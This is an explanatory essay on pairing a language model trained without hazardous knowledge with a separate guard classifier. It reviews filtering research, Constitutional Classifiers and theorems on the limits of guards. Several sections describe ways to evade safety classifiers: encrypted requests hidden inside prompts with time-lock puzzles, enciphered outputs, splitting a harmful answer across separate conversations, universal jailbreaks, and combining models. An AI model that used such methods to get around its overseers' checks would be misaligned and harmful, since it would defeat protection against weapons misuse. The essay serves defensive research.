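# Separate guard classifiers around language models trained without hazardous knowledge

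## The design of an ignorant generator with a knowledgeable guard

A large language model is a program that learns to write text from statistical patterns in an enormous body of existing writing. That body usually includes virology papers and chemistry textbooks, so a model that helps a student revise for an exam may also be able to help someone who means to do harm. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. Developers can also remove dangerous text before training, so the model never learns from it, or place a separate program between the model and its users to block dangerous requests and answers.

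One proposal combines these last two safeguards by using two models. The generator, which writes the answers, is trained on data without the hazardous material. The guard, a separate classifier, is trained on hazardous examples and decides which requests and answers get through. Calling a model "ignorant" of a subject means only that it cannot produce correct statements about the subject from its parameters alone.

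### The objection and the reply

Adding a separate guard trained on hazardous text answers an old objection to filtering such text from the generator's training data, that a model never trained on a hazard may fail to recognize a request about it. The blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021) made an early version of this objection, using racist text as its example. It argued that parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, rather than shelter the child from it. The post also expected filtering to become less effective as models improve, because a better model can work out how to write a racist essay from the other essays in its training data.

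Experiments on toxic language support the worry. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text made a model worse at both writing and identifying such text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, saw the same pattern in OLMo 1B, a small open model trained on data screened for toxicity. Of the versions they compared, the original model wrote the least toxic text and was the worst at telling toxic comments from civil ones. Extra training on harmless Reddit sentences did not help it.

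It is less clear that this objection carries over to weapons science. Insults consist of words that appear in other contexts in every model's training data, whereas a laboratory protocol consists of specific facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suspect that the objection holds for propensities such as toxicity but fails for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that filtering is more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Filtering also helps because a model that fails to recognize a dangerous question still cannot give an answer it has never learned.

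The ignorant model also retains some ability to recognize the subject it wasn't trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data and found that the models still told medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, though they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A narrower objection remains, that an ignorant generator is a poor judge of which questions within a field are worrying. This matters most when someone else supplies the facts it lacks.

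Wang and colleagues' own remedy uses a single model both to generate text and to recognize toxicity. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every next token (a word or a piece of one). Their method withholds the reward on risky tokens, or turns it into a penalty, but leaves those tokens visible as context for the harmless ones that follow. The resulting models recognized toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same comments, and they didn't write more of it. The remedy looks weaker for weapons science, because a model that can understand a hazardous passage has learned something from it. Rathi and Radford tried both hiding medical tokens completely and leaving them visible without a reward. In their largest models, retraining the medical ability took only about a quarter as much text when the tokens had been left visible as when they had been hidden.

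Using a separate model to recognize misuse avoids this compromise because the generator can stay ignorant. When a new kind of misuse appears, the developer can retrain just the guard, which is a far smaller job than retraining the generator.

### Building the two models

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. Suppose, then, that a company wants a chatbot that can discuss biology but cannot give medical advice.

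Hazard filtering removes the unwanted subject from the training corpus before pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as the first and often the most computation- and data-intensive stage of development. The corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to sort them. To filter out material on biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. Their stricter filter discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to review flagged documents from the last phase of training.

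The classifier gives each text a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the developer sets a threshold above which the text is removed. A false positive removes a harmless text, such as a page on cheesemaking that mentions mould, while a miss leaves a medical text in the training data. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed weapons-related text from training data at the AI company Anthropic, using a threshold of 0.939. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing alone scores 25%, so filtering appears to have reduced the model's hazardous knowledge without eliminating it. The harmless abilities they measured showed no significant drop.

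The company could build the guard by following Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, also from Anthropic. They wrote rules in ordinary language for what to permit and what to forbid. A helpful-only model, which is trained to assist with any request, then wrote examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. They fine-tuned other language models on these examples to score text for harm. Fine-tuning is a shorter course of training that follows pretraining and fits a model to a particular task. They did not try to make their generator ignorant. In the medical stand-in, a model with full medical knowledge would write the guard's training examples.

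### One request, step by step

A user types a question about a red eye. The input classifier scores it first, and if the score exceeds the threshold, the user gets a refusal and the generator never runs. A question this plain would probably be blocked. Suppose instead that the user words it vaguely and it gets through.

The generator now tries to answer. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models attributed red eyes to "a combination of factors such as a red eye". Other answers were fluent but wrong, such as one that described dry lips as a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

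The output classifier reads the answer while the generator is still writing it. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. If x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, and y = 1 marks a harmful answer, the score is

pₜ = P(y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ),

and the service cuts the answer off at the first t where pₜ exceeds the threshold. A user may therefore see the opening of an answer that the guard goes on to block. If the score stays low to the end, the whole answer goes out. Some guards are exchange classifiers, which read the answer together with its request, because the same paragraph can be innocent after one question and damaging after another.

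The red-eye answer is about medicine but contains no medical knowledge, so a guard that scores by topic blocks it, while a guard that scores by usable content releases it. Neither decision leaks medical knowledge, but releasing the answer may leave the user with false advice.

The generator may answer correctly if the user pastes in two pages of an ophthalmology textbook, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use biological text placed in the prompt. Only the guard can then block the answer, but it has more evidence to classify because the textbook pages are part of the request.

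This design assumes closed weights, meaning that the developer keeps the model's parameters on its own servers and passes every request through the guard. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and run the model without the guard.

### Where the hazardous knowledge sits

The two layers give four possible arrangements. The table describes each under closed weights.

| Design | Location of the hazardous knowledge | Who can reach it |
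|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | The generator | Any user whose request the generator does not refuse |
| Filter only | The removed documents and the filter; remnants in the generator | Staff; users reach the remnants and whatever text they or their tools supply |
| Guard only | The generator, the guard and the guard's training examples | Staff; users who get past the guard reach everything in the generator |
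| Both layers | The guard, its training examples, the removed documents and the filter; remnants in the generator | Staff; users who get past the guard reach only the remnants and supplied text |

The design in the last row is attractive because an attacker who gets past the guard can extract much less from an ignorant generator. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends input and output filters only as one component among several, because disguised or indirect wording can often defeat them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the underlying model unchanged, so an attacker who gets past them can still reach it.

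The developer still holds the hazardous knowledge, but outside the generator. Someone must keep a helpful-only model to write the guard's examples, and that model is more dangerous than the one on sale. Filters can also hold hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues tried fine-tuning a model on harmful documents and flagging any text that the model predicted unusually well, though they did not adopt this method for their final filter.

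The layers may also fail together. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, notes that similar classifiers can filter both live traffic and training data, and that content which escapes a classifier in one job will escape it in the other. Chen and colleagues' chosen filter was a classifier built by Sharma and colleagues' method. If a company uses one classifier for both jobs, a topic it misses stays in the generator's training data and also gets past the guard on the generator's output. The proceedings suggest using a slower, more capable model to filter training data offline, which would help somewhat.

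The arrangement also restricts legitimate users. Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, so a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs virology would need a second model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the missing material, which would make the generator's ability to use supplied text an advantage. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, have tested a method that trains a single model with a removable compartment for each sensitive subject. Anthropic has not applied it to any of its production models.

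### What has to be true for the design to work

The case for an ignorant generator with a knowledgeable guard rests on four claims.

1. Detection can be separated from generation. At the least, one model must be able to recognize hazards on behalf of another that knows nothing about them. A stronger version would have the guard itself recognize hazardous text without being able to write it. The toxicity experiments show that recognition improves with exposure, and they leave open how much exposure a guard for scientific hazards needs.

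2. Ignorance makes the guard's job easier. Rathi and Radford suggest that an advanced model without the relevant training would have to reason at length to reach a hazardous answer, and that the reasoning would give a classifier far more text to judge. They did not test this. Fluent nonsense could pull the other way, by adding false positives that an informed generator would not cause.

3. The developer can keep the guard's own knowledge safe. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier is a language model, and its training included a term that rewards predicting the next token of the example answers, harmful ones among them. Such a guard may be able to write some of what its makers built it to catch. A thief who copied it could then get more out of it than out of the generator.

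4. The arrangement survives tools and release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that no downstream user can reactivate a capability that a model never learned, and adds that retrieval can still feed the model the missing information. A sceptic can press this further. If the guard is good enough to stop a generator that looks everything up, it is hard to see why the generator needed to be ignorant in the first place. If the guard is not good enough, the ignorance protects only against people who cannot find the text. And once the weights are public the guard is optional, so the fourth row of the table collapses into the second.

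Researchers have mostly tested one layer at a time, and no published study appears to compare all four rows of the table. Sharma and colleagues put guards around a generator they had not made ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, filtered their generators' training data and tested the generators without a separate guard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also tests filtering alone, in models of protein sequences, and measures how much computation it takes to restore the lost capability by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to a joint test by combining filtering with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The combination held up better across their attacks than either method alone. But circuit breaking alters the generator, so the result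 is little evidence of how well a separate guard would work with an ignorant generator.

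## Theory: whether detection can be separated from generation

### Why judging can be easier than answering

Computer scientists distinguish finding a solution from checking one, which is often much less work. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains the difference for a chain of deductions. Writing the chain requires discovering steps that fit together from beginning to end, while checking it only requires judging whether each step follows. *The Future of Facts* (2026) draws a parallel with human memory, in which recalling a name is a different task from recognizing it. A guard is in the checker's position because it reads a request or an answer and never has to write one.

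Hazardous knowledge only partly fits this picture, because much of it is factual. If a protocol gives a temperature, following the steps will not reveal whether it is right. The evidence that models verify facts better than they produce them is mixed. *The Future of Facts* cites one study that found no such gap in Qwen-2 on a set of factual questions, and attributes this to the training data covering those facts well. It also cites a study of a different kind of task, in which models seemed better at generating than at verifying.

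A guard classifier has an easier task than a fact-checker because it only has to detect that a text is a protocol of a forbidden kind. It doesn't have to check details such as temperatures. But to safely let through confidently worded, incorrect protocols from a generator trained without hazardous knowledge, the guard would need enough of that knowledge to recognize the errors.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers some encouragement that a guard could learn to recognize hazardous text without learning to write it. The paper proves that language models whose own word probabilities double as scores for answers can learn to score answers without learning to write good ones. In its experiment, such models learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles (round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once) but could not produce them. However, a reader can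 check a Hamiltonian cycle using only what is on the page, whereas a guard for protocols learns from hazardous facts.

Detection is easiest when the developer knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of stopping a model from revealing secret strings. A program that searched each answer for a fixed list of secrets let none through across 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The program follows a fixed rule that a prompt cannot change. Nobody can write such a list for dangerous biology, because the same procedure can be worded in too many ways. A guard for biology has to judge meaning, so it must itself be a model that can make mistakes.

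*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal case for separation. It splits a system into a "creative" part that proposes answers and a "boring" part that accepts or rejects them. The boring part has the easier kind of problem because it receives the proposed answer as a hint. The paper's theorem covers completeness, which means behaving properly when nobody is attacking, and security against a specified attacker. If each part has both properties for its own requirement, the combined system has both properties for the two requirements together.

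The theorem supports building the two models separately, but it assumes a secure guard already exists. Villa and colleagues also describe the guard as similar in complexity to the generator, and think this may be unavoidable. The theorem therefore doesn't support pairing a large generator trained without hazardous knowledge with a small guard that takes little compute to run.

### The formal case against

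Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no efficient input classifier can work. They assume an untrusted generator, a guard that runs much faster than the generator, and a varied supply of innocent prompts that the guard must let through. They also assume that time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a long, predictable time to solve, are secure.

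In the puzzle they use, the setter picks two large primes p and q, publishes their product n together with a random number r, and takes as the solution

r^(2^t) mod n.

A solver who doesn't know the primes p and q has to square t times in a row, starting from r, and extra processors don't help. The setter knows the primes and can use them to shorten the exponent, which gives the solution almost at once.

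In the proof, an attacker uses the puzzle to hide a request inside an innocent-looking prompt. Ordinary text can be worded in many ways, and the attacker chooses wording that encodes an encrypted request and a puzzle whose solution unlocks it. The guard finishes running before it can solve the puzzle, and without the solution the prompt is practically indistinguishable from an innocent one. The generator has time to solve the puzzle, so it recovers the request and answers it.

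The theorem relies on a generator that Ball and colleagues construct with the decoding routine built in. They concede that its behaviour is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that any existing model behaves this way. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when thieves used a flaw once thought theoretical to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. Two further theorems drop the requirement that the guard be weaker than the generator and cover any guard that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any practical one), but the generator must either share a secret key with the attacker or have a public key that the attacker uses. A final variant covers guards that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them.

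Ball and colleagues accept that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognize, so their result on output classifiers concerns cases in which it isn't. They make the stranger assumption that a "harmfulness oracle" fixes how harmful each answer is and that neither the generator nor the guard can consult it. The oracle represents what would happen if somebody acted on the answer. For any generator, they construct a second generator, which hides a message in its choice of words, and a second oracle, which decodes the message and counts it as harm. No efficient guard can tell the two generators' answers apart, even if it runs for longer than the generator does.

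Villa and colleagues describe this as a covert channel between the generator and the judge of harm. They object that such a generator would already fail their completeness test, because it does harm even without an attacker. The theorem still establishes that an answer can be harmful in a way no practical guard could detect. A laboratory protocol is a poor example, because it has to be plain enough for the user to follow.

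Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply computability theory to the problem in *LLM Censorship*. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A guard that must judge code by what it does will therefore be wrong about some programs. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory and doesn't strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a guard would be wrong about the programs people actually ask for.

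Glukhov and colleagues' other theorem applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, such as a cipher, and that the user may know how to reverse it when the guard does not. If a text is forbidden, its enciphered form must be forbidden too. But any permitted text could be the enciphered form of some forbidden one, so a consistent guard must permit everything or nothing. In practice models make mistakes when they transform text, though tools such as code interpreters reduce them. Glukhov and colleagues also exempt guards that see both the request and the answer, since the request may contain the instruction to encipher. They did not consider guards that read a model's internal activations.

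Glukhov and colleagues' most practical argument does not depend on cryptography. A user can ask for individually harmless parts of a harmful answer in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. A guard that judges each exchange on its own cannot detect the combined result. However, the user must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues say the danger has to be assessed case by case.

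Glukhov, Han and colleagues tested this idea in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024). They took questions from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that borders on biological threats, and kept those that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. An attacking model then put related, milder questions to a larger model behind the same guard. The attack drew out more information than a standard jailbreak and set off the guard less often. With one attacking model, the guard flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak, typically out of six.

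In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) put several kinds of filter around existing models and gave the filters increasing amounts of computation. The rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero. The exact level is weak evidence because they identified harm largely by keywords, which can mistake a warning for an instruction. They attribute this plateau to safety training making harmful answers less likely but leaving the underlying capability in place. They suggest that eliminating the remaining harmful answers may require changing what the model can represent, and hazard filtering is one way to do that.

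### Whether the theorems apply to an ignorant generator

The theorems on input classifiers matter much less when the generator lacks the hazardous knowledge. Ball and colleagues prove that a disguised prompt gets nearly the same answer as the original model would have given to the plain request. If the original model has no useful knowledge, an attacker who gets past the guard still receives a useless answer. Their output theorem has the same limit. Its lower bound on the hidden harm is a multiple of the harm that the original model's answer would have done, so the bound is close to zero when that harm is close to zero.

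An attacker might try to hide the missing knowledge in the prompt along with the request. Under the time-lock theorem, the hidden message must be very short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter, the number that sets how hard the encryption is to break. The theorems that use keys allow far longer messages, in principle several textbook pages, but they apply only if the generator is built to cooperate with the attacker. A developer who trains its own generator has some power to prevent that.

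When the generator is trained without hazardous knowledge, the developer also has a reason to run a guard that is just as capable, because the guard has knowledge that the generator must not have. Ball and colleagues assume that the guard must be weaker, arguing that a guard as powerful as the generator could simply replace it and would itself need aligning. They raise a similar objection to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues that a cautious "Scientist AI" should screen the prompts of a more powerful system. A guard that returns only a yes or a no also reveals much less of its knowledge than a chatbot does. Running a guard as large as the generator would be expensive, but the time-lock theorem would no longer apply to the design.

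Training a model without hazardous knowledge also weakens the argument from ciphers, because a wrong answer is still wrong when encrypted. It does little to weaken the argument from Rice's theorem, which concerns the difficulty of judging a program regardless of who wrote it, since a model trained without virology can presumably still write code.

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data helps least against users who combine harmless pieces of information into something dangerous, because a filter that removes only dangerous documents leaves those pieces in. A broader filter also removes some related material, which leaves users fewer pieces to combine but makes the model less useful to honest biologists.

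The impossibility results are therefore a weaker objection to this design than to a guard around a model trained with hazardous knowledge. They rule out a guarantee that the guard will catch everything, but no developer should rely on such a guarantee. Developers need to know how many misses the design can tolerate.

### How good the guard has to be

A simple model helps here. Let m be the share of hazardous exchanges that the guard misses, and let u be the usefulness of the missed answers compared with an unfiltered model's, where 1 means equally useful and 0 means useless. Then

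residual harm = m × u.

The result is a fraction of the harm that an unfiltered, unguarded model would do in the same exchanges. The figures below are invented, with the developer's tolerance for residual harm set at 0.02.

| Generator and mode of use | Usefulness u | Largest tolerable miss rate m |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 0.02 |
| Filtered, closed-book | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Filtered, open-book | 0.9 | about 0.022 |

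Closed-book means that the model answers from what it learned in training, and open-book means that the prompt contains the text it needs. In the closed-book case, the model's ignorance appears to let the guard miss five times as many exchanges for the same harm. If documents in the prompt bring u back to 0.9, nearly all of that allowance disappears. The measured values of u will differ, but O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use biological text in the prompt, which is reason to expect u to rise in the open-book case.

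The guard has to be good enough for the worst mode of use that the service permits, not just for the average exchange. If a tenth of hazardous exchanges are open-book, average usefulness is 0.27, and a miss rate of about 0.074 seems tolerable. But attackers choose how they use the system, and once they discover that supplying documents works, they will all do it. Residual harm then rises to about 0.067, more than three times the target.

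A developer could instead use two thresholds, a strict one for exchanges that contain technical documents and a looser one for the rest. This keeps some of the benefit of the model's ignorance, but most of the wrongful refusals then fall on people who paste scientific papers into a chatbot, many of whom are scientists. Switching off file uploads and web search would be a simpler way to keep u low, but it would make the product worse, and users could still type the text in.

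Glukhov and colleagues derive a rule with the same structure from information theory. They measure how far a conversation raises an attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer. If p₀ is the attacker's probability for the correct answer beforehand and p₁ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

Their proposed defence returns a real answer only some of the time and an empty one otherwise. To keep the expected leakage per exchange below a limit ε, the service may answer with probability at most

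t = ε / (leakage of the worst possible question),

or always, if that ratio exceeds 1. With ε at 0.01 and a worst question that leaks 0.5, again invented figures, the service could answer only 2% of the time. If hazard filtering reduced the worst leakage to 0.1, it could answer 10% of the time. An ignorant generator therefore does earn a more lenient guard, but the allowance depends on the worst question and not on the typical one.

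Their measure also handles supplied documents better than u does. An attacker who already has the right papers starts with a higher p₀, so the measure counts only what the model adds. In the m × u model, an open-book value of 0.9 combines the generator's contribution with the attacker's. A generator that only repeats the attacker's document scores high on u but adds almost no danger, while one that corrects the document or fills in a missing step adds a lot.

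When researchers discover a hazard after the generator's pretraining, the generator was probably trained on the relevant text, so u is close to 1 for that subject. The developer can retrain the guard quickly, but the guard has to be as accurate on that subject as one around an ordinary model.

### Correlated misses, repeated attempts and universal jailbreaks

Multiplying m by u is safe only if u describes the answers that the guard actually misses. Since researchers have mostly tested the layers one at a time, a developer would have to take u from tests of filtered generators and m from tests of guards. Multiplying those two figures assumes that misses are unrelated to usefulness. In general,

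residual harm = m × ū + Cov(M, U),

where M is 1 when the guard misses an exchange and 0 otherwise, U is the usefulness of the answer, and ū is the average of U over all hazardous exchanges, caught or missed.

The covariance can matter as much as the product. Suppose half of the generator's hazardous answers are worthless and the other half have a usefulness of 0.4, so ū is 0.2. If the guard misses 10% of all these answers, the product is 0.02. Residual harm is only 0.004 if the guard misses 18% of the worthless answers and 2% of the useful ones, but it is 0.036 if those rates are reversed.

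Useful answers could be easier or harder for the guard to catch than useless ones. They may be easier to catch because correct technical detail gives the guard more to recognize than vague nonsense does. The long reasoning that Rathi and Radford expect of an ignorant model would have the same effect. Shared blind spots would make useful answers harder to catch. Suppose that a hazard filter misses one topic in ten and the guard also misses one in ten. One topic in a hundred gets past both if the misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if the developer uses a single classifier for both jobs, and the generator is well informed about those topics. Training the two classifiers on different examples should help, although two teams working from the same list of known threats will overlook the same unknown ones.

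Attackers also try more than once. If each attempt at a question has an independent chance m of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the guard is about 64% if the guard misses 2%, and over 99% if it misses 10%. Multiplied by usefulness, this gives about 0.64 for the unfiltered generator with the stricter guard and 0.20 for the ignorant one with the laxer guard, so ignorance looks better than the simple product suggests. An attacker who keeps asking the ignorant model eventually gets everything it can offer on that question, which isn't much. Some of its guesses may be right, but the attacker would need other knowledge, or a laboratory, to tell which.

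This advantage shrinks if the service suspends accounts. If it suspends them after ten blocked attempts, about 18% of attackers get an answer past the stricter guard and about 65% get one past the laxer guard. Weighted by how useful the answers are, the figures are 0.18 and 0.13, but the second rises to about 0.59 if the attackers bring documents. A low miss rate is therefore valuable even when each miss does little damage, because a service notices attackers through their blocked attempts.

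Repeated attempts on different questions are harder to contain, because an attacker can combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if one exchange leaks at most ε, k exchanges leak at most kε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. A service that wants a fixed limit on total leakage has to tighten the limit on each exchange as k grows, so honest users get fewer real answers. An attacker who can open new accounts can increase k without the service knowing.

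The most serious failure is a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field. A developer who reports only the average miss rate, m, does not reveal whether its guard has this weakness. Suppose an attacker needs correct answers to ten questions and the guard has a 2% miss rate. If the misses are independent, the chance of getting all ten questions past the guard in one try each is about one in a hundred quadrillion. If the misses all come from one strategy in fifty that works on every question, the chance is 2% for an attacker who picks a strategy at random, and close to certain for one who has read about the strategy that works.

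Once such a strategy is public, m is close to 1 and residual harm is close to u, so only the generator's lack of hazardous knowledge limits the damage. In the invented example, the limit is 0.2 in closed-book use but 0.9 in open-book use. Someone determined enough to find or buy a universal jailbreak is also likely to have the relevant papers, so both safeguards would fail together in the cases that matter most.

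The attacker's other tools also raise u. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that an attacker can give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong, well-behaved model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model without safeguards. In tests that included vulnerable code and hacking scripts, the combination succeeded much more often than either model alone. Testing a filtered generator alone can therefore underestimate u. If the generator is excellent at general chemistry and a freely available model has the facts it lacks, the attacker can use both, and the guard checks only the harmless part of the work.

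## Training records: where a guard's hazardous examples come from

A guard learns what to block from examples of dangerous requests and answers. The developer of an ordinary chatbot can use a version of that chatbot to write them. A model trained without hazardous knowledge could probably write plausible requests, which take less knowledge than answers, but its answers would be wrong or empty, so the guard would never see a correct one in training. The developer therefore needs hazardous text from another source, and most of these sources leave the developer with something worth stealing.

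### The pipeline behind Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues made their examples synthetically. They describe the process step by step, though they leave out some details for security.

The developers start with written rules, which they call a constitution. For a guard against chemical weapons, one list covers the forbidden topics, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, producing them, turning them into weapons and evading export controls. A second list covers what the guard should let through, including ordinary chemistry (baking, fireworks, soap), everyday subjects such as gardening, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as fake IDs, which this guard isn't meant to block. Adding examples based on the second list improved the guard's robustness by over 40%, probably because developers set the guard's threshold so that it refuses few honest users. If the guard confuses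 school chemistry with weapons chemistry, they have to raise the threshold, and more attacks get through.

A helpful-only model then writes requests on the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Even this model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, so a second language model removes the accidental refusals. If these stayed in the data labeled "harmful", the guard would learn to block refusals.

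The next step, augmentation, creates variants of the examples that keep their meaning. Software translates the examples, paraphrases them, varies the standing instructions that accompany them and puts them in known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once. Each variant keeps the label of the original example. Guards generally improved with more training data and more kinds of variation.

The last source of examples is automated red teaming, in which the helpful-only model writes new attacks based on descriptions of known ones, including multi-turn attacks. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each attack draws a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, because low-quality attacks can make the guard worse. Automated red teaming improved their first guards, but they dropped it from the later chemical-weapons guards because the supposedly benign examples it produced were too close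 to the forbidden topics and made the labels less clear.

Finally, they fine-tune the guard on all this material and on harmless requests and answers that they collected from contractors rather than customers.

The pipeline needs a model with hazardous knowledge at nearly every stage. That model writes the dangerous answers and the new attacks, shows whether an attack works, and supplies the reference answers for testing the finished guard. Sharma and colleagues had helpful-only models answer each forbidden question, turned the answers into a rubric of key facts, and scored attackers by how many of those facts they extracted. A developer whose only generator lacks this knowledge could not train the guard this way or measure how well it works.

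Choosing which model to fine-tune into a guard raises the same difficulty. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a Claude model that had only been pretrained. Models further trained for harmlessness, or purely for helpfulness, made worse guards, probably because that training had already given them a standard for what counts as harmful. The guards also wrongly blocked hard chemistry questions far more often than easier ones. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to limited understanding of the subject, and larger guards generally made fewer such errors.

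A guard built from the filtered generator's own pretrained model would probably be weakest at the boundary between permitted and forbidden science, where it is needed most. That model was trained on little of the subject, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models could recognize medicine but struggled to tell its branches apart. If so, the developer needs a second pretrained model that was trained on the hazardous material, even though reusing the first might save money.

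### Existing documents and expert sets

The easiest source to obtain is the text that the hazard filter removed. At O'Brien and colleagues' discard rate of 8.42%, filtering even a hundred million documents would yield more than eight million rejects.

Most of these rejects may be harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%, so 56% of the documents it flags are false alarms, and it catches 98% of the documents in the target class. The rejects from pretraining are unlikely to be purer, because only the keyword blocklist sorted them. Even a correctly flagged document contains a lot of unrelated text. In Rathi and Radford's medical stand-in, only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

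The discarded text also has the wrong form, because it consists of papers and web pages, whereas a guard judges requests and answers. A developer could use a language model to turn the discarded documents into training conversations, much as O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory but a layperson could answer only by consulting the abstract.

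The model that does the rewriting might not need to be trained on the subject. Filtered models can use biological text in the prompt, so a helpful-only version of the filtered generator could perhaps write the guard's examples when given a discarded document. This is speculation, and even if it worked, the examples would have a narrow range. They would repeat what individual documents contain and would rarely show the more worrying kind of answer, in which a model combines several sources or supplies a step that the papers leave out.

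Experts can provide cleaner material, though in smaller amounts. Subject specialists wrote the WMDP-Bio questions, and the test's makers also share a "forget set" of 24,453 documents with researchers who register for access. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to pick out key terms from this set for their blocklist. The questions also need care, because some can be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and O'Brien and colleagues had 868 questions left after removing every one that three other models could guess from the answer options alone.

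A more basic limitation is that WMDP-Bio tests proxy knowledge, chosen because it is safe to publish. A guard trained on public expert sets would learn from material related to the hazardous knowledge and would have to generalize to the hazardous knowledge itself. A developer could commission experts to write truly hazardous examples, but it would have to pay them again whenever the rules changed, and the finished set would be as sensitive as anything a helpful-only model could write.

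### Borrowed teachers and written policies

A developer could instead use another company's knowledgeable model. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the milder tasks of extracting keywords and writing test questions. But a closed model should refuse to write detailed answers about weapons, so the developer would need its maker to grant access to a helpful-only version.

Open-weight models are easier to use for producing hazardous examples, because anyone can remove their refusals by fine-tuning. But if a freely available model can produce examples good enough to train the guard, an attacker can download the same model and bypass the guarded service. Training the generator without hazardous knowledge then protects very little. Open models are therefore most practical as a source for subjects where this design adds the least protection.

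The teacher's ability matters as well as its knowledge. Rathi and Radford labelled their training data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they warn that labelling models with such a lead become harder to find as the trained models grow. A frontier developer's only model trained on the hazardous literature might be older and weaker than its new generator. That teacher could write correct examples of basic material, but the generator, working from documents a user supplies, might produce more sophisticated answers than any in the guard's training set.

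The developer could also give the guard a written policy instead of examples. Sharma and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each exchange from a description of the forbidden content. They also tried letting it reason before answering, and giving it 32 worked examples. All three versions were less robust than guards fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding more examples to the prompt helped, but it made the prompt longer and still left the guard less robust than the fine-tuned ones.

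The comparison doesn't cleanly test whether a guard can do without hazardous data. The 32 examples came from the synthetic training set, so a helpful-only model had written them. The versions with no examples still relied on whatever Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned about chemistry in pretraining. With a written policy, the developer doesn't need a file of dangerous answers, but the guard must already know enough to apply the policy.

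A policy is still useful in the first days after a new hazard appears, because someone can write one in an afternoon. The developer can run a prompted guard while the teacher generates examples for a trained one.

### A knowledgeable twin

The most natural teacher for the guard would be a model as capable as the generator, but with the missing hazardous knowledge restored. Its examples would share the generator's style and show what the generator could have written with that knowledge. It could also serve as the second model that vetted laboratories need.

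The simplest way to make a twin is to continue training the filtered model on the discarded text. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still quite expensive for an attacker. They infer this from experiments in which starting to filter 40% of the way through training made the filtering about ten times less effective. They did not build a twin and measure the cost.

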